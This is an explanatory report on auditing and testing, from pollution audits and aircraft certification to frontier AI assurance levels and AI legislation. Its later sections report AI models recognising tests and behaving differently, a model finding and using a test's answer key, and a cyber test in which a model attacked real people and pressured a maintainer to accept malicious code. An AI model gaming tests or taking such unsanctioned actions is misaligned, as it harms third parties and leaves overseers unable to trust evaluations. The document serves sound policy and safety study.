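The auditor has to take more on trust when she has less access to non-public evidence. For several years the accounting firm EY accepted documents from a trustee as proof that Wirecard, a German payments company, held large sums in Asian bank accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the money probably didn't exist. EY would have found this out much sooner if it had asked the banks directly.

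Access is of little use if the auditor can't afford to report what she finds. Arthur Andersen signed off on the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud came out. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the case as a warning to auditors. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, so a candid report could have cost the firm more than $50 million a year.

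If nobody publishes an auditor's report, the company can hide bad findings and hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Publication doesn't help much either unless someone can act on the findings. Investors can sell their shares when an auditor refuses to sign the accounts, but people who live near a dangerous plant need someone with the power to shut it down.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

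The best evidence on how to design an audit comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories likely to pollute heavily have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories, in which the researchers worked with the state regulator to try a different arrangement.

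The researchers left about half of the factories under the old rules. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of these factories soon after the audits. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors had made them up.

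Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported much more truthfully under the new one. The old system's main problem was evidently how it chose and paid auditors, not a shortage of honest ones.

Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Their owners presumably expected the regulator to find out about high pollution and act on it, since the regulator could already close a factory or have its electricity cut off. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment.

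The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve if factories still paid the auditors. Soot is also far easier to measure than the quality of a company's safety practices, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and expect a similar reading.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator with too few engineers may let the maker's staff do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. They know the aircraft better than FAA officials do, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

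Boeing gave the 737 MAX new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. A false reading from a single sensor could activate it. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, and none told the FAA. Boeing later made the software more powerful without telling the FAA officials who decided on pilot training, and those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees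 who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

The FAA had relied on aircraft makers' employees for decades while flying became steadily safer, so delegation alone does not make aircraft unsafe. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. But delegation depended on Boeing's employees passing on bad news, and the FAA had no good way to notice when they didn't.

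The FAA also failed to act on its own evidence. After the first crash, it estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed the FAA as a model for regulating AI. In a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length, he calls for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models. Using outside testers would avoid the conflict of interest at Boeing, but it would not by itself prevent a company from withholding a result like the one from the simulator, because outside testers also depend on the company to tell them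 what it already knows.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much an outsider depends on the company. They range from a few weeks of testing on one system to permanent monitoring that could catch a company trying hard to cheat.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could find | What it could miss |
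|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Testers put questions to several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and see some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals; systems outside the audit |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | At least several months | Partial view of the models' inner workings; test logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews with staff | Carelessness; a company's selection of its most favourable test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
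| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Full access to all models, relevant staff and safety decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | As for AAL-3, plus checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

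The auditor's confidence rises with each level. After an AAL-1 audit, she could say that three weeks of testing had produced no evidence that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, she could say that she had repeated the company's tests and that the company had followed its release rules for this model. At AAL-3, she could add that she knew of every large training run.

In January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 with enough investment, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and anything higher costs several million dollars a year.

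At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so the audits that are feasible now can address doubts about a developer's competence much better than doubts about its honesty. These audits are still very useful, because the companies' record this year is worst on competence. But people who think a company would lie to its auditor have no reason to be reassured when it passes an audit at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

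An AAL-1 audit also covers only one system. If that system were a product already on sale, the public would have learned little from the audit about this year's accidents, which happened in tests, research and internal use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it has never released.

Audits of AI go out of date quickly, too. A company may change a model's filters or add a new feature a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse automatically when one of them changes.

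### State law

American states have begun to turn such proposals into law. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safeguards, because they have much of the expertise, and has government bodies verify what they disclose.

Verification has been the weaker half. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious enough to require a report under the law.

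Illinois went further in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law also sets rules for the auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results.

California began by regulating auditors. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition reports that only registered auditors may conduct or offer AI audits. In the version of SB 813 that legislators analysed in July, meeting the minimum standard would show only that a system obeyed state law, and an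 advanced standard would be for systems that did substantially better.

For now, California has rules for AI auditors, but neither law requires an audit, and the register need not be fully running until January 2029, according to de Boer in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Illinois does require audits, although the profession has not agreed on what an adequate one involves.

Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December as AB 1, would give California's auditors a role. The state would assign evaluators to work inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. A state emergency office could order a company to contain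 an incident or disclose information about it.

The state would choose the evaluators, so a developer could not shop around for a lenient one, as steamboat owners did under the 1838 Act. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the bill's text, California's attorney general is co-sponsoring the bill and some OpenAI staff have endorsed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could displace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules among the act's aims. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size.

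| Developer | Who is covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
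| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the bodies that carry out the continuing assessments. Each body would report at least every six months, sending its findings to the government and the developer at the same time so the developer could not soften them first. The lead assessor would sign a statement that the report was accurate and left out nothing material, that her organisation was qualified and had no conflict of interest, and that it had followed the rules. The developer would then publish a redacted copy of the report.

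Assessors would have to decide whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This decision takes much more than technical skill, because the assessor, a private firm, would have to weigh possible cures for disease against a chance of mass death. Hansson's objection to judging risks by total benefit would apply in full.

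The developer would choose and pay its assessor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The bill forbids making payment for the yearly audits depend on the result, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed assessors to the Under Secretary. Other provisions make up for this. The government could order a further assessment to check an earlier one. It would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had reported the problem and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

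A developer that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. Over a year that comes to $365 million, or about 11% of average yearly AI spending for the smallest company in the top tier. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense for the sums of money, which inflation erodes, but officials would need to lower the computing threshold over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the bill, and the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

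States could no longer make their own rules requiring developers to be transparent about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. That would probably override the audits in Illinois and the embedded evaluators proposed in California. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers for violations.

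OpenAI supports parts of the bill, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal audit requirement. Like the superintelligence bill, this bill will lapse if it has not passed when the next Congress begins, on 3 January according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Even if the bill is enacted, the largest developers might not need a licensed assessor until about eighteen months later, because it allows 180 days to write the licensing rules and a year after the first suitable body gets its licence.

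### Objections to compulsory audits

Sceptics doubt that anyone knows how to audit a general AI model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues concede that no criteria are both accepted and detailed enough. A law that orders audits anyway could repeat the mistake of the 1838 Act, which specified no test.

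An auditor can answer some important questions without settling what counts as dangerous. She can check whether the company ran the tests it describes, whether it left out bad results, and whether it released a model that had failed the company's own criteria. Such a compliance audit is modest, but it would mean that somebody had checked many of the developer's promises. It would not settle the harder question of what the tests themselves can establish.

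There are also too few auditors. Many people with the right skills work for frontier AI companies or own shares in them. Regulators of financial auditors worry when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each below 15%, and there are barely that many frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting experts with recent ties to the industry work as specialists under a lead auditor without such ties. They want the number of auditors to grow rapidly without a loss of quality, but warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver would encourage them to cut corners.

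The same shortage makes capture more likely, where auditors come to serve the companies they check. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one California's emergency office. This pattern matters even if none of them did anything wrong, because an auditor who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

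Evaluators who work inside a company get better access but may come to defer to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, it asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and people he interviewed in 2009 described examiners who deferred to the banks. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce this problem, but they would lose some of what they had learned.

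Another objection is that audits favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more customers. The cost seems too small for this to matter much. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would be 1% of the yearly research budget of the smallest developer to which California would assign an embedded evaluator. In reply to the charge of regulatory capture, Mowshowitz argues that AB 1's meaningful restrictions apply only to the frontier companies, and so would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. The objection would be stronger if legislators later applied AAL-3 or AAL-4 to small companies.

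### Who checks the auditors

If people need an auditor because they distrust the developer, those who distrust the auditor need someone to check the auditor, and so on. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the work of accounting firms. But the accounting firm KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

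A second layer of checking still helps, because it can be much smaller than the first. Suppose an auditor would gain $50,000 in future business from a false report, and a second team repeats one audit in five and always catches a lie. The auditor does better by reporting honestly if getting caught costs more than $250,000. If the team repeated only one audit in fifty, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million, which might be more than a small firm owns. If the second team chooses audits at random, the company doesn't know in advance which of its reports will be checked again.

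Rival auditors can also check developers' claims. If two auditors each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if they run the same tests on the same model, the second may miss whatever the first did, and the chance that both miss the flaw stays close to 30%. Brundage and colleagues therefore want AAL-4 audits to use several teams with no shared dependencies. Rival auditors also need a reason to contradict each other, and they won't have one if the developer hires them both.

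Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful even when no one is repeating their work. The FRONTIER Act would remove most of that liability. People could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A hospital that lost its records in an attack by a badly audited model could claim nothing from the assessor. Legislators may have feared that no insurer would cover a small firm against a catastrophe, leaving no one willing to do the work. Capping damages at perhaps ten times the audit fee would make the risk insurable and still give assessors something to lose besides their licence.

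Outsiders can also check an audit if the auditor publishes her methods. But a developer who knows the test questions can train an AI model to answer them correctly. Auditors can publish their procedures and reasoning while keeping the current questions secret, and release old questions once they have written new ones. A university group could then repeat an old test on a publicly available model.

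Each checker needs another checker until someone can compare a report with the facts and would gain by exposing a mistake. In Gujarat, an engineer not paid by the factory could measure the same chimney again. AI auditors have fewer facts they can recheck, though records of computing use and logs of past tests are a start. A society that distrusts every company and official can still learn something from people who distrust each other, provided they can all see the evidence.

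### Whether checks raise public trust

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as monitoring, a code of conduct or independent certification. But that question encourages people to say yes, and experiments have produced more mixed results.

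In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a certification label. Labels raised trust and willingness to use the systems, especially where the stakes were high. In interviews, however, people thought a label could ease their worries about privacy more than their worries about whether the AI worked well.

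*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that trust seals had no general effect on trust in AI systems, though a seal did raise trust among people who trusted the institution that issued it. Participants wanted verification most, but they understood seals based on it least well.

Telling citizens about good practice may do even less. In *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?*, Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2023) told citizens about measures such as legal compliance, human oversight and technical robustness in government AI projects. This had little or no effect on trust or support. People's existing trust in government and in AI predicted their answers much better.

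In all three experiments, people responded to short descriptions, so the results can't show how ten years of audits would affect trust, particularly if some of those audits embarrassed powerful companies. The results suggest that a federal seal would be slow to gain trust in the United States, where many people doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Slovic's result for the citizens' board suggests that an auditor's power to stop something may matter more than a certificate.

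An audit can also protect people without changing whom they trust. In an experiment in Gujarat, factories polluted less because their owners expected auditors to report honestly. This protected neighbours whether or not they had heard of the experiment.

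## Checking the technology itself

A company can pass every audit and still sell a dangerous product, because even an honest developer may not know what the product will do. Someone therefore has to test the technology itself, though even a long run of successful tests proves less than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a device fails with an unknown probability p each time someone uses it. If one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% when p is higher than about 3/n, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure. With one failure in n uses, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

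| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a program that people use 100 million times a day would fail about 100 times a day.

The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use. Three million miles in Arizona sunshine are poor evidence about driving in snow. The system must also stay the same, because a new version may fail where the old one did not.

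Engineers need far fewer trials when they understand how a thing fails. Boiler inspectors under the 1852 Act needed only one test a year, because a boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will almost certainly hold its working pressure. The makers of thalidomide, a sedative, thought they had evidence of this kind because they could not kill rodents even with enormous doses. But the drug's worst danger was to human embryos, and the company had not tested for that.

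### Drug trials

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with missing or shortened limbs and other damage, and many died. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in Germany in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the deformities.

Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States in the early 1960s. A 1938 law required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and let them start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who handled the application, thought the safety evidence was poor and kept asking for more. Meanwhile the American company, Richardson-Merrell, gave doctors about 2.5 million tablets to try on patients, and these harmed a small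 number of babies. Kelsey's caution about the company proved justified in 1962, when federal inspectors found that it had falsified animal data on another drug, which caused cataracts.

Congress changed the law that October. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval and had to provide "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that a drug worked. Whether a drug works bears on safety, the problem that had prompted the change, because nearly every drug has some risk and a patient has no reason to accept any risk from one that does nothing. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved under the old law, it judged about 30% of them ineffective.

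Companies now usually test a drug on people in three phases. They first give it to 20 to 100 volunteers to find a tolerable dose, then to up to several hundred patients, and finally to as many as 3,000. In the last phase, researchers normally assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. A company therefore can't make its drug look good by giving it to the healthier patients.

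The companies still pay for most of these trials. But FDA staff reanalyse the results patient by patient and inspect the hospitals, and a 2007 law requires companies to register most trials publicly, which makes failed trials harder to hide. People who distrust a drug company can therefore be reasonably confident in its drug.

Even a trial of 3,000 patients can miss rare harms. By the rule of three, if none of them suffers a side effect, it may still affect up to one patient in 1,000. A harm that strikes one in 10,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing in the trial, so regulators also have to collect reports after approval.

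In 1998 the FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. About 10,000 infants had received it in trials, and five of them had developed a dangerous bowel obstruction, too few for the researchers to blame the vaccine. Doctors' reports revealed the problem within a year of approval, and the manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999. The risk of the vaccine causing an obstruction was about one in 10,000.

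The developers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants, and the first of these vaccines reached the American market in 2006. Meanwhile, rotavirus was killing roughly half a million children a year, nearly all in poor countries, where RotaShield would probably have prevented many more deaths than it caused. An American infant with diarrhoea could usually get to a hospital, so the same evidence supported withdrawal in the United States and continued use in much of Africa.

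The 1962 law also had a more general drawback. Peltzman, the economist who doubted that the 1966 car safety law saved lives, calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and about 16 a year afterwards. He thought patients had lost more than they gained. But some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the decline had begun before 1962. His figures are better evidence that testing slows innovation than that it left patients worse off overall.

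### Counting miles

Drug regulators can require trials before a product goes on sale. This turned out to be impractical for self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

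Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That almost matches Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but Waymo doesn't pass their test, which allows no deaths, because its cars have been involved in a few fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo that had stopped in traffic.

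Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare them sooner. Waymo's published rates imply roughly these totals.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes no matter who was at fault. It takes the figures for human drivers from police reports in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because the police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Luck doesn't explain the record on serious crashes either. Waymo's fleet had three, and although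 its long-run average might be as high as nine, that would still be 85% fewer than expected.

But the company chose the method and did the calculations itself. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, provides an outside check. The researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which nearly matches the company's own estimate. The results varied by city. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

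The more serious criticism is that companies must report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors, and it considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. The journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo has also changed its software many times, so the 271 million miles were driven by many versions and are not a test of the current one. All of the data come from five mostly warm areas.

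Still, this is strong evidence that Waymo's system injures far fewer people than human drivers do, at least on city streets like those where it already operates.

### Whether a good record changes minds

Many Americans remain afraid of self-driving cars. In the American Automobile Association's yearly survey, the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, and was still 61% in early 2025. Only 13% said in the 2025 survey that they would trust one. Waymo expanded throughout that period and built up a good record.

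The fear may not be a response to Waymo. Most respondents had never ridden in a driverless car, and the question covered driverless cars from every company. Safe trips also don't make the news. Slovic's students hardly raised their trust in a nuclear plant after a year without problems, and they would probably react the same way to a million miles without incident.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented safety information, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Better crash statistics could have eased doubts about Cruise's cars, but they could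 not have shown whether its managers were telling officials the truth.

A good record may therefore change people's decisions more than it changes their feelings. An insurer can set a lower premium, or a city can allow more cars, while most residents are still nervous.

### Why AI models are harder to test

A robotaxi does one job, and everyone can agree on what counts as a crash. But people keep finding new uses for a general AI model, so testers can't draw up a sample of tasks that will represent real use for long. At 10,000 trials a day, testers would also need 300 days to complete three million, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model.

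The rule of three also treats failures as random, whereas criminals search for them. If one request in a million produces dangerous instructions, an ordinary user will probably never make that request, but someone who finds it can repeat and share it.

This year the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the measured abilities of the models it tested changed when it let them use more computing power during a test. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March. During a web research test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the answer key and used it, so a high score on that test was no longer evidence of research skill.

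### Models that recognise tests

An AI model, unlike a drug, can often detect that it is in a trial. If it behaves better as a result, the trial will overstate how well it behaves in ordinary use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) worked with two AISI researchers on *EvalDetectBench*, which measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

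Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their results are evidence that the models can recognise tests, but don't show whether the models act on this.

Testers cannot rely on a model to say when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for the previous version. But the newer model mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0%. A tester who relied on such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often.

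Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss an experiment by OpenAI and the research group Apollo in which a model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on the answers of several openly available models. The effect probably differs between models and tasks, so testers would have to measure it each time.

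Developers don't always estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to examine Claude Mythos 5.2, and found that in 43% of audit transcripts a belief that it was being tested had affected a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

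Suppose a model deceives its users in 5% of tests, and a regulator will accept up to 10% in real use. If the model deceives users 20 percentage points less often whenever it recognises a test, the rate in real use is 25%. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap between the rates in tests and in real use the evaluation differential, and prove that it can't be determined from an average score. If half of a sample came from tests and half from real use, a model that behaved perfectly in every test and badly in all real use would average 50%, the same as a model that behaved well half the time in both.

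Repeating the test doesn't help, because even three million clean trials would show only that the model behaves well when it detects signs of a trial.

### What happened in July

The AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project was part of a larger exercise described in AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured refused to accept its malicious code.

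Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went wrong. That rate shouldn't be expected in ordinary use, because AISI had removed safeguards that the public versions have and had set up some of the tasks incorrectly. The setup errors gave the model reason to think it couldn't succeed within the rules, though it sometimes broke the rules even when it could have succeeded without doing so.

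The runs weren't independent either. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A tester who assumed the runs were independent would have treated several connected failures as separate.

The other five models took no unsanctioned action in their 44 runs, but an average of about nine runs per model is too few to rule out frequent misbehavior. A model that misbehaved a quarter of the time would get through nine runs without incident about one time in thirteen.

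AISI could not be certain when the model knew that its actions were real. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

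So believing that it is being tested, rightly or wrongly, can make a model behave worse as well as better. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation just because the model thought nobody was real. What happened in July supports this advice, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones is still dangerous. AISI (2026) points out that the problem also extends beyond testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

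A test with real internet access resembles real use but can harm real people. A sealed test is safer, but the model may more easily recognise it as a test. After the incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers can also make sealed tests more convincing by closely copying real working conditions. Some earlier models could not reliably tell such tests from real use, though newer models may be better at it.

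### Uses that testing can support

Some conclusions hold even if a model recognises every test. If it helps plan a cyberattack in a test, it is able to do so, whatever it believed at the time. Tests are weaker evidence that a model rarely does something, because it may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested. A model that deceives people less often than some limit during tests may exceed that limit in ordinary use. Tests can therefore give society better reasons to withhold a powerful model than to release one.

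Testing can support adoption when the job is narrow and people can count the mistakes. In a Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI program helped decide which scans needed a second reader. Screening with AI detected 29% more cancers, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill, but cancers found between screenings, a sign of what screening missed, were no more common in the AI group.

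The trial tested the program on the job it would do, with radiologists still reading the scans. Anyone who doubted the manufacturer could look at the number of cancers. A hospital that installed a new version would need new evidence, but it could collect this from its own patients and go back to having two radiologists read each scan if the program began to miss cancers.

A general assistant with control of the hospital's email, patient records and payments is much harder to test, because nobody could list all its possible mistakes beforehand. The hospital could still let it draft letters for a clerk to check, without allowing it to send anything, change a record or make a payment. If the assistant behaved worse than it had in tests, the clerk might have to throw away a lot of letters, but the assistant could not spend the hospital's money.

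## Conditional trust: permission that can be widened or withdrawn

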